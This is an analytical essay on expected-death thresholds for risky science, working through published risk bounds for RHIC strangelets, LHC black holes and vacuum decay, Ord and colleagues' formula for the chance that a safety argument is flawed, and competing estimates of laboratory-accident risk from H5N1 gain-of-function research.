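The second step is the weak one, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and whatever it makes keeps moving. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest and survive. If collisions made strangelets only in this way, every one made on the Moon would break up, and the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC is safe.

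Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, since some of these collisions are also head-on. Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. They calculate that the gas that forms a typical star would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old, so strangelets would be destroying stars at a rate of 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p a year. Each destroyed star would resemble a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and would have noticed a new kind even half as common. So 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p must be less than 0.0025, which makes p less than 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC's risk over ten years is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁸.

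If strangelets consumed stars much more slowly than they would consume the Earth, the light would be fainter and the bound a hundred times weaker.

### Bounds on both sides of the line

Here is what the various bounds allow for ten years of running, with 6 billion people alive:

| Argument | Assumption about strangelets | Bound on probability | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | Iron collisions make them at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
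| Supernovae | They destroy stars quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Supernovae | They destroy stars very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold make them, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon | Iron makes them, but only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon | Only nuclei as heavy as gold make them, at RHIC's energy | 1 | 6 billion |

Whether the experiment is above or below the 10,000-death line therefore depends on which nuclei and energies the assessor thinks are relevant. The last row is closest to what RHIC does, but it provides no bound because too few nuclei that heavy have hit the Moon that fast. Busza and colleagues take the first row most seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is a reasonable stand-in for gold.

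All of these are bounds rather than estimates, and Kent notes that under current theory the true risk is exactly zero. An assessor who used the committee's model would get about 10⁻²⁵ expected deaths instead of 60,000. An expected-harm rule needs to specify which kind of number it uses, because the two results here differ by almost 30 orders of magnitude.

The Moon bounds are also less strict than they look. They are based on an expected total of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, and Kent points out that the Moon would then still have had a 37% chance of surviving. Using the rule of three to reach the usual 95% confidence triples each bound, so the 12,000 deaths in the gold row become 36,000 and the 60,000 become 180,000.

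Both groups of physicists overstated what they had shown. The first version of the committee's paper gave weaker bounds and described two of them, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, as "a comfortable margin of error". Those bounds allow 600,000 and 120,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, Busza and colleagues withdrew the phrase and wrote that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent thought this an adequate scientific response, but was troubled that, as he understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

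Kent later guessed that the mistake came from overestimating the margin of safety that the Moon's survival seems to provide. If a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon should have been destroyed 10,000 times over, and its chance of surviving would be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But dividing the risk at RHIC by 10,000 also divides the exponent by 10,000, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster at RHIC gives the Moon a survival chance of e⁻¹, the same 37% as before. Dar and colleagues made a similar mistake when they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. At their bound, the expected number of disasters over that time is one, so the chance of at least one would be 63%.

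The physics also had gaps. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent discussed ways the bounds could fail. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to stop inside the Earth and start growing, but not the millions of years it would take to end up in a star, in which case the supernova argument would fail. The Moon argument would still hold, but it fails if strangelets emerge only at rest from head-on collisions. Busza and colleagues accept that, under both assumptions together, there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

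They regard this as a reason to distrust worst-case reasoning, because each assumption is contrived and evading a bound does not make a strangelet more likely. Their point is fair, but it means the case for safety rests on theory, so we need to know how likely the theory is to be wrong.

### The formula for argument failure

Ord and colleagues give a way to include this doubt. A physicist who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk has calculated the probability of disaster on the assumption that the argument is sound. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is not. A disaster must happen in one of these two cases, so

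P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability of two things both happening is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the chance if it is not.

Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a billion, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all of the risk comes from the possible flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total risk.

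This also applies when physicists conclude that a disaster is impossible, as Bethe did about igniting the atmosphere. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) may still be above zero because the argument could be wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about a safety argument should raise the estimated risk when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. In general, doubt could just as well lower the estimate, and for a calculated risk of 10%, the correction would be too small to matter.

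### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. If T, M and C mean that each of these is adequate, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The model depends on the theory, but the accuracy of the calculation does not. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3-in-1,000 chance of failing.

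Ord and colleagues give examples of all three kinds of failure. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory. He calculated it from the Earth's heat, and it was far too low because nobody then knew about radioactivity. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 was a failure of the model. Its designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected lithium-7's contribution, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Castle Bravo is the more worrying precedent for colliders because its designers were expert physicists who knew the stakes and understood the basic theory.

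There are some rough error rates for calculations. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of their statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. One analysis estimated that biomedical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones.

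The literature on RHIC contains errors, though risk assessors are probably more careful than the staff of a busy hospital ward. Busza and colleagues write that RHIC would produce almost eighteen orders of magnitude fewer collisions than the Moon has undergone, but their own figures give just under seventeen. Kent's published critique mistakenly doubled one of the committee's bounds, and he corrected this only in 2015, after Johnson queried it. AI Impacts, retelling the story, writes 10⁻⁵ as one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand.

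None of these slips made a disaster more likely, which points to a difficulty with the formula. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument, and calculate that a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. But many of those steps could be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting the conclusion much. If P(¬A) includes harmless mistakes, P(X|¬A) has to be correspondingly low. An assessor will exaggerate the risk if they take P(¬A) from the rate of all errors but estimate P(X|¬A) as if physicists had got everything wrong.

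### The Large Hadron Collider with a limit of 10,000

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, which was about to start. Since both terms of the formula are positive, P(X) is at least as large as P(X|¬A) × P(¬A). With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping expected deaths below 10,000 requires

P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) < 10,000 ÷ 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 in a million

They used a limit of 1,000 deaths as their illustration, which is ten times stricter. This is the highest chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, that each limit allows:

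| Chance that the argument is flawed | Limit of 10,000 deaths | Limit of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

"Probing the Improbable" says it would be bold to put the chance of a flaw in the LHC safety argument as low as 1 in 10,000, and bolder still to put the chance of disaster given a flaw below 0.15% without a substantial argument. The paper finds no plausible figures that keep the LHC's expected deaths within 1,000.

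The higher limit makes this easier but doesn't settle the matter. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1%, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw gives 6,500 expected deaths and no review, while a 1-in-1,000 chance gives 65,000 and requires one. Nobody can measure either probability well enough to say which result is right.

Nobody knows P(X|¬A), but the committee's four conditions help in estimating it. All four would have to hold for a disaster to happen, so the world could still be safe even if physicists were wrong about strangelets. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is 1 in 1,000, the 10,000-death line falls at a P(X|¬A) of about 0.15%. If a flaw left each condition with an independent 10% chance, the chance that all four hold would be 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, well below that line. At 20% each, it would be 0.16%, which is about at the line. The conditions are not really independent,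 since they all depend on the same theory of how quarks interact, and a deep mistake in that theory might affect several at once. Still, experts can argue more usefully about four specific conditions than about the overall chance of disaster if everyone is mistaken.

Ord and colleagues used their figure as an acceptance limit, so by their numbers the LHC should not have started based on its latest safety report alone. If the figure were used as a review trigger instead, the same calculation would only call for a group that included people from outside physics to examine how likely the safety argument was to fail and what would follow if it did. This is close to what Ord and colleagues recommend.

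### What the Brookhaven report missed

An argument about a different possible disaster at RHIC did turn out to have an important flaw. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough collision might start a bubble of more stable vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Busza and colleagues relied on earlier work by Piet Hut and Martin Rees to assess this risk. Cosmic rays in the part of the universe that could have affected us have produced about 10⁴⁷ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, and none of them can have started such a bubble, because we are still here. For gold nuclei, this argument put the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

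In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that our survival so far is poor evidence that we are safe, because observers always find that their own planet has survived, however rarely planets do. Even if a typical region of space were sterilised every 10,000 years, anyone who asked how often this happens would be living in a region that had escaped.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) models this selection effect simply, with two probabilities: that a catastrophe strikes, and that observers exist afterwards. Suppose these are 50% and 1% for each of 1,000 planets. Observers would then exist on the 500 planets that the catastrophe misses and on five of the 500 that it strikes. Only five of these 505 planets would have traces of a past catastrophe, so their observers might conclude that the risk was about 1% instead of 50%.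 If nobody could survive the catastrophe, no observer would ever find traces of one.

The effect weakens the arguments about strangelets and black holes much less. All the planets from Mercury to Neptune still exist, as do many stars more than 10 billion years old, and most of them could have been destroyed without killing us. But a vacuum bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light from whatever it had destroyed, so astronomers could never detect one before it reached Earth.

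Tegmark and Bostrom therefore relied instead on the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum bubbles were common, few regions would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that a given region is destroyed less than about once in a billion years. On their reading of the Brookhaven report, natural collisions are at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to cause such a disaster. The risk from accelerators would therefore be below 10⁻¹² a year, or fewer than 0.0065 expected deaths a year in a population of 6.5 billion.

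Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, replied that this argument contained a "fundamental error". An asteroid can destroy a planet only once the planet exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer how common they are from when the Earth formed. The argument works only for disasters that can ruin a region before its planets form, such as vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes, and they rely on the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay and on surviving planets and stars for most of the other disasters.

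Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. He wrote that, on cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven analysis supports a factor of only ten. The bound would then be 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or 0.65 expected deaths a year.

RHIC had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published. The episode supports Ord and colleagues' view that safety arguments by excellent physicists can contain serious mistakes. It is also some evidence that P(X|¬A) is low, because the risk still looked tiny after others had repaired the argument. In both papers, people who had not written the original argument found the problem, which is a good reason for outside review whatever the threshold.

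### Stacking separate arguments

The usual remedy for a fallible argument is to add others that do not fail for the same reasons. By the time the LHC was ready, most of the concern was about microscopic black holes, which physicists expected to evaporate at once, in a process called Hawking radiation. Critics asked what would happen if they did not. Ord and colleagues praise the answer in Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), which has three parts:

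1. Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would decay rapidly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge. The ones made by cosmic rays would then be as dangerous as the ones made by the LHC, and the Earth has survived those.
3. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than it will naturally last, or grow fast enough to have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

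A disaster can happen only if all three arguments fail. If the failures are independent, their chances of failing multiply. Suppose that each argument has a 1-in-100 chance of failing, and that there is a 10% chance of disaster if they all fail. The risk is then 1 in 10 million, or 650 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion. With only the first argument, the risk would be 1 in 1,000, or 6.5 million expected deaths.

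Multiplying the chances of failure understates the risk if the arguments can fail together, as with safeguards in a laboratory. If the first argument fails because physicists have misunderstood gravity, the others may fail too. Suppose that the second and third each have a 1-in-5 chance of failing in that case. The risk rises to 4 in 100,000, or 260,000 expected deaths. This is still 25 times lower than the risk with one argument, but the project would need a review. Kent notes that combining the theory with the astronomical bounds might be reassuring for RHIC, but that the bounds rely on some of the same theory.

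Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but did not calculate a probability. Anyone applying an expected-harm rule would have to estimate the probability themselves. They could at least take the arguments one at a time, asking specialists in gravity about the first and specialists in dead stars about the third. Ord and colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that one team argue that the experiment is dangerous while another assesses it neutrally.

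### Whether every new experiment would need a review

Many physicists have resisted this way of thinking. Dar and colleagues remark that someone can always invent a special hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. For example, strangelets might be stable only up to the mass of the Earth, so that every star could contain a strange core without anyone noticing. They estimate that this would require tuning the theory's constants to about 1 part in 10⁴⁹, and they see no reason to worry about such a coincidence. Their estimate holds only if the theory is right, so it cannot rule out an error in the safety argument. But it does show that a loophole can be logically possible and still deserve almost no weight.

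According to Kent, some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test" instead, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is lower than the natural risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ a year. With 6 billion people, that is 6 expected deaths a year, so the test is far stricter than the 10,000-death line. Kent rejects it because an unavoidable natural risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. The test also does not account for the chance that the safety argument behind the risk estimate is wrong.

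A more serious worry is that the formula would send every novel experiment to review. Suppose reviewers gave each one a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flawed safety argument and a 1% chance of causing extinction if the argument was flawed. Each experiment would then carry a 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction, or 80,000 expected deaths at today's population, which is above the threshold for review. But if scientists ran 10,000 novel experiments a year, the total annual risk of extinction would be about 10%, which is very hard to believe.

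Our survival so far can't fully refute the idea that new experiments often risk destroying the world, because we couldn't have observed any other outcome. Smaller disasters are better evidence, since people survive to record them. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the method behind a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller accidents. If new experiments often had unforeseen effects large enough to destroy the world, many more of them should have destroyed a building or a town. The Castle Bravo explosion was much larger than predicted, but it was a bomb test, not an experiment expected to be harmless.

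Reviewers should set P(X|¬A) separately for each experiment, based on whether anyone has described a way for it to cause a catastrophe and whether nature has already done something similar many times. When they compare collisions with other events, they also need to look at how concentrated the energy is rather than the total. The total energy of a gold collision at RHIC set a record for accelerators, but Busza and colleagues point out that hitting a fastball involves far more. Older colliders had already produced more concentrated energy than RHIC would.

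These questions would exempt most new experiments, but not all colliders. For the lead collisions planned at the LHC, at about 30 times RHIC's energy, Dar and colleagues found that their safety margin was smaller by a factor of about 53,000, because cosmic rays of that energy are much rarer. Over ten years, their bound on the risk becomes about 1 in 1,000, which allows more than 6 million expected deaths. They suggested improving the bound, and noted that it would be about 100 billion times stronger if iron nuclei were as good as lead at making strangelets. Before the machine starts, a reviewer could ask nuclear physicists whether iron is a fair substitute for lead.

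Physicists have since done similar work for a proposed collider several times more powerful than the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) calculated how many stable black holes it might make and how many would stay trapped inside the Earth. They also re-examined what such black holes would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars. They excluded stable black holes with an electric charge and identified the theories in which a neutral one could grow large within the lifetime of the Solar System. Reviewers of that collider would have a short list of theories to ask about years before anyone had to decide whether to build it.

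## Pathogen research and estimates from laboratory accidents

Laboratory workers sometimes catch the diseases they study, and their employers report at least some of the cases, so a risk estimate for a pathogen experiment can start from real accidents. An estimate for strangelets can't, because nobody has ever observed one. The later steps of a pathogen estimate are much less certain, and two published estimates for the same kind of research differ by a factor of about 40 million.

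The research concerns the H5N1 strain of bird flu, which has killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from one person to another. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered it so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. Selgelid recounts that an American advisory board first wanted the groups' papers published without their methods but later approved publishing revised versions in full. The papers came out in 2012. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

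### Infections, pandemics and deaths

Estimates of the risk from an accident usually multiply three numbers:

expected deaths = infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection starts a pandemic × deaths in the pandemic

An infection that nobody notices is already an escape, because the worker goes home with it. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, filled in the numbers for a laboratory working on a virulent, transmissible flu virus:

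1. From 2004 to 2010, American laboratories licensed to handle the most dangerous pathogens had four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels of containment. They had operated for 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of 0.2% a year.
2. Models give a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker starts a global outbreak. The chance of a pandemic is then about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
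3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, then about 7 billion. Between 1% and 60% of those infected might die.

Lipsitch and Inglesby give the result as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, a range that includes the 10,000-death line.

The paper as first published has an error in its low estimate. It puts the deaths from a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion, but a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths is 200 expected deaths, a tenth of the 2,000 it reports. The expected deaths are probably about right, and the "2 million" should have been nearer 20 million. Multiplying the paper's inputs (24%, 7 billion and 1%) gives about 17 million deaths, and a 0.01% chance of that is 1,700 expected deaths, or roughly 2,000.

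Lipsitch and Inglesby repeated the calculation with records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, whose staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work. That is about 1% per full-time worker per year, which implies between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths for each year of one worker's time, enough to reach the threshold. The national records give a rate about 170 times lower per person, partly because they count everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, including people who seldom do.

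The 0.2% rate is probably also too low because the four infections come only from level 3 laboratories, while the 2,044 laboratory-years include levels 2 and 4 as well. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, report that they asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the number of level 3 laboratories but did not get it. However, most research on enhanced flu viruses takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, so an average level 3 laboratory may not represent them well.

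### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Fouchier made the most of those extra precautions. In January 2015, Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same national records and adjusted them for his own laboratory. Each row below shows how much one adjustment lowers the risk compared with Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate:

| Adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
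|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access, not the American average of 34 | 3.4 | Headcount |
| Only viral infections count | 4 | None of the four involved a virus, so he uses "less than 1" |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Vaccine about 65% effective |
| Antiviral drug after an exposure | 5 | Drug about 80% effective |
| Infected staff shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
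| Quarantine | 100 | One contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

He concluded that a worker would catch the virus less than once in a million years, and would catch it and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. The second figure is for an infection that spreads to someone else, not for a pandemic, although he derived it from the 5% to 60% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used as the chance of global spread. Even if every such infection killed 1.4 billion people, his figure would imply at most 0.04 expected deaths a year.

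The first five adjustments make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the other three make an infection about 20,000 times less likely to spread. The death toll accounts for none of the gap, because Fouchier called the assumed fatality rates unrealistic but did not offer alternatives.

The most obvious factors for a critic to challenge are the round ones of 10, 100 and 100, which together lower the estimate 100,000-fold. But without all three, the estimate would still be between 5 and 3,600 expected deaths a year, about 390 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and the laboratory would stay below the threshold. To put it above the threshold, a critic would also have to challenge some of the smaller factors.

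### The reply to Fouchier

Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged most of them. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, they object that recording no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, only slightly below 0.2%. If only half of those laboratory-years involved viruses, the bound would be 0.3%. They add that workers have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in other countries, including China, Singapore and Russia, and that laboratories often fail to report infections.

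They also think Fouchier counts some protections twice. Many of the workers in the American records had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so those infections happened despite the precautions. They estimate that treatment and vaccination would reduce the spread of the virus from an infected worker by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, instead of 100.

Their most damaging objection is that the drugs and the quarantine only help if someone notices the exposure. They cite a simulation in which an escape had a 5% to 15% chance of going undetected. Suppose we accept Fouchier's infection rate, but assume that nobody notices 5% of infections and that his precautions against spread do nothing in those cases. The chance of spread is then about 500 times higher than he calculated, and his figure of 33 billion years falls to 66 million. He missed this by multiplying the two factors of 100, because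 one oversight can defeat both precautions.

The accident may happen outside the laboratory that took the precautions. In three incidents in 2014, CDC staff removed dangerous material from containment by mistake. They thought samples of anthrax and Ebola were harmless, and they did not know that a flu sample contained H5N1. Fouchier's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff would not protect people in another building who received such a sample.

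A risk of one event in 66 million years would still be negligible, but a threshold decision depends more on how confident anyone can be in Fouchier's whole argument. Lipsitch and Inglesby apply Ord and colleagues' point that when an estimated risk is very low, an error in the model behind it may be more likely than the event itself. Their own estimates range from 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths a year. If reviewers thought there was a 1% chance that the highest figure was right, that alone would add 14,000 expected deaths a year, and the laboratory would need a review. If the alternative to Fouchier's estimate were 2,000, the laboratory would stay below the threshold even if he were certainly wrong. Reviewers therefore need to know which end of the range is more plausible.

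### How deadly the virus would be

The fatality rate, which varies from 1% to 60%, is the largest source of that range. Fouchier argues that 60% is much too high because people with mild H5N1 infections never see a doctor and so aren't counted. He adds that no ferrets died after catching the virus through the air. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that there is little evidence of large numbers of missed mild cases, and that only six ferrets caught the virus this way, so the true death rate could be as high as 46%. When researchers put the virus directly into ferrets' windpipes, both the altered strain and the original killed all of them.

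Fouchier also expects a virus adapted to ferrets to spread less well between people. This is plausible but awkward for him to argue, because he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the experiments were meant to show what might happen in humans.

Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the strains made this way would be highly lethal and transmissible in people and the rest would be fairly harmless. Expected deaths per laboratory-year would then fall by a factor of four, to between 500 and 350,000. Nobody would know beforehand which strains were dangerous, so the laboratory would have to treat them all as dangerous.

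### Klotz's calculations

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's figures of 8,700 and 109 expected deaths come from Klotz, in *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise*, which uses American infection records from 2003 to 2017. Klotz found ten infections in 4,067 facility-years that had gone undetected or unreported at first, a rate of about 0.25% a year. He then took a 15% chance that such an infection starts a pandemic, which is within the 5% to 40% that different models give. For the deaths, he assumed that the virus infects 15% of 7.7 billion people and kills 2% of them, about as deadly as the 1918 flu:

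0.25% × 15% × 23.1 million ≈ 8,700

Using 290,000 deaths, the low estimate for an ordinary flu season, gives a result of 109. At the higher figure, expected deaths from a single facility pass the 10,000 threshold in its second year.

Small changes to the inputs would take it across in the first:

| Change to Klotz's higher estimate | Expected deaths per facility-year |
|---|---|
| No change | 8,700 |
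| Add four infections that may also have gone unnoticed | 11,900 |
| Pandemic infects 24% of people instead of 15% | 13,900 |
| Infected worker has a 5% chance of starting a pandemic | 2,900 |
| Facility is ten times safer, as Fouchier assumes | 870 |
| Infection rate from reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 55,000 to 98,000 |

The lowest figure Lipsitch and Inglesby give for past pandemics is 24%, which is arguably a better choice than Klotz's 15% because the 15% comes from seasonal flu.

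The last row is the most worrying. Klotz used a freedom-of-information request to obtain reports that laboratories had sent to NIH, and found 13 undetected or unreported infections. He estimated a rate of 1.6% to 2.8% a year, several times the rate in the other records, and could not fully explain the difference. Four of the 13 were tuberculosis infections that never became active, and some of the others may have involved milder pathogens that workers handled less carefully. Some institutions may also have begun reporting only after a serious accident, which would make accidents look more common than they are. Klotz tried to correct for this in his lower figure by assuming that all 58 institutions had been operating since 2004 with no earlier infections.

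Klotz identified 14 facilities worldwide and calculates that together they carry a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a pandemic, or about 120,000 expected deaths a year. Fouchier had argued that the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, because natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. That rate is only six or seven times Klotz's estimate for the 14 facilities. Kent's objection to the asteroid test would still apply even if the ratio were much higher.

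Klotz and Fouchier also argued directly about the Rotterdam laboratory. In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), Klotz illustrated the risk with a 0.03% chance of an infection reaching the community, a 10% chance of it then causing a pandemic, and a possible toll of 140 million deaths, which gives 4,200 expected deaths. Fouchier objected in his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not justified how he adjusted for the laboratory's precautions. The criticism was fair, but Fouchier had no measurements of the precautions' combined effect either.

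Official risk estimates can also change greatly between assessments. When the US Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Kansas for livestock diseases, its first assessment implied a chance of about 70% that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. Its revised assessment put the chance at 0.11%. The annual chance fell from about 2.4% to 0.002%, or roughly 1,100-fold. Klotz and Sylvester quote a National Research Council committee that blamed the low figure partly on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". An applicant who can revise an estimate this much could get almost any project below a review threshold.

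### The Gryphon study

NSABB (2016), the advisory board that had considered the ferret papers, describes Gryphon Scientific's gain-of-function study as an independent assessment. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives two ranges from it: a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic, and 4 to 80 million deaths from a laboratory outbreak of flu. Their product is:

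- Low end: 0.002% × 4 million = 80 expected deaths a year
- High end: 0.1% × 80 million = 80,000 expected deaths a year

This estimate only multiplies two quoted ranges, which don't fit together well. The probability is for research on potential pandemic pathogens, many of them modified, while the death toll is for unmodified flu viruses. Other researchers have suggested that an escaped modified virus could kill up to a billion people, which would raise the top of the range to a million expected deaths a year. The calculation also assumes that the lowest probability goes with the lowest death toll, and the highest with the highest. A virus that spreads easily would probably raise both the probability and the death toll, but nobody has shown that the extremes of the two ranges match.

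Gryphon did not design its study for this kind of calculation. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the advisory board that the assessment was comparative, measuring how much riskier work on modified viruses was than work on natural ones. Gryphon used relative risks because too much of the data needed for absolute risks was missing. A laboratory can use relative risks to decide which modifications to worry about, but not to determine whether a project is above or below 10,000 expected deaths. If a modification makes an accident ten times worse, a project's expected deaths might rise from 10 to 100, or from 5,000 to 50,000.

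The Gryphon probabilities also cover a whole country for a year, so they can't be compared directly with figures for one laboratory. As a rough conversion, if a quarter of Klotz's 14 facilities are American, his figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.13% that one of them starts a pandemic, slightly above the top of Gryphon's range. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply about 0.04% to 0.4%. These estimates share some data and cover somewhat different research, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation, but they are all millions of times higher than Fouchier's.

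### Unnoticed infections and disputed outbreaks

Human error causes 67% to 79% of laboratory incidents, depending on which of Klotz's sources is used, which limits how much better equipment can help. Regularly testing staff would address the weakest point in Fouchier's argument, since it could find infections even when nobody remembered an exposure. If tests caught 80% of the infections in Klotz's higher estimate before the worker infected anyone, expected deaths would fall from 8,700 to about 1,700 a year.

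Testing workers' blood for signs of past infection would also show how many infections the records miss. This would improve the estimate of how often infections happen, although the tests usually come too late to stop an outbreak. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that many high-containment laboratories do not routinely do such testing. If the records have missed half of the infections, Klotz's figure should be 17,400 without regular testing and about 3,500 with it. A laboratory that starts testing may therefore look more dangerous in its records while becoming safer, and reviewers should be careful not to penalize it for this.

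Klotz and Sylvester go further and propose quarantining staff after an extended shift, before they leave the containment area. This would work even if the tests failed, provided the quarantine lasted longer than the virus takes to cause symptoms. They also want these laboratories in remote places, with full-time technical staff and with scientists directing the experiments by video.

Past outbreaks could test the rest of the calculation, but their origins are often uncertain. Klotz and Sylvester list the 1977 flu pandemic among outbreaks that began in laboratories. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, the leading explanations are a laboratory accident and a vaccine trial that went wrong. Fouchier says that we don't know what happened, and that laboratories had much weaker containment then. The difference in containment limits what 1977 can show about a modern laboratory, though some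 laboratories that work on flu today are less careful than his.

The origin of COVID-19 is even more contentious. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites a 2024 study in which most experts thought a natural origin likely, but about a fifth thought some other origin more likely than not. The answer would make a large difference to estimates of this kind. If risky virus research had caused one pandemic in 10,000 laboratory-years, the rate would be 0.01% per laboratory-year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. If it had caused none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03%, but the true rate could be far lower.

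### Deliberate misuse

Accident records don't measure the risk that a scientist will steal a virus or that a stranger will recreate one from a published paper. Lipsitch and Inglesby ask for separate estimates of both risks, since scientists have used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm before. They acknowledge that most scientists are very unlikely to do this.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon considered misuse about as serious as accidents. Doubling Klotz's figure of 8,700 to account for misuse would put a facility over the threshold in its first year. But Gryphon's judgement is about a whole field, and the risk of misuse must vary a great deal between projects. A virus that anyone with ordinary skills could rebuild from a paper poses a greater risk of misuse than one that only its inventors can grow, even if the two are equally likely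 to infect a technician.

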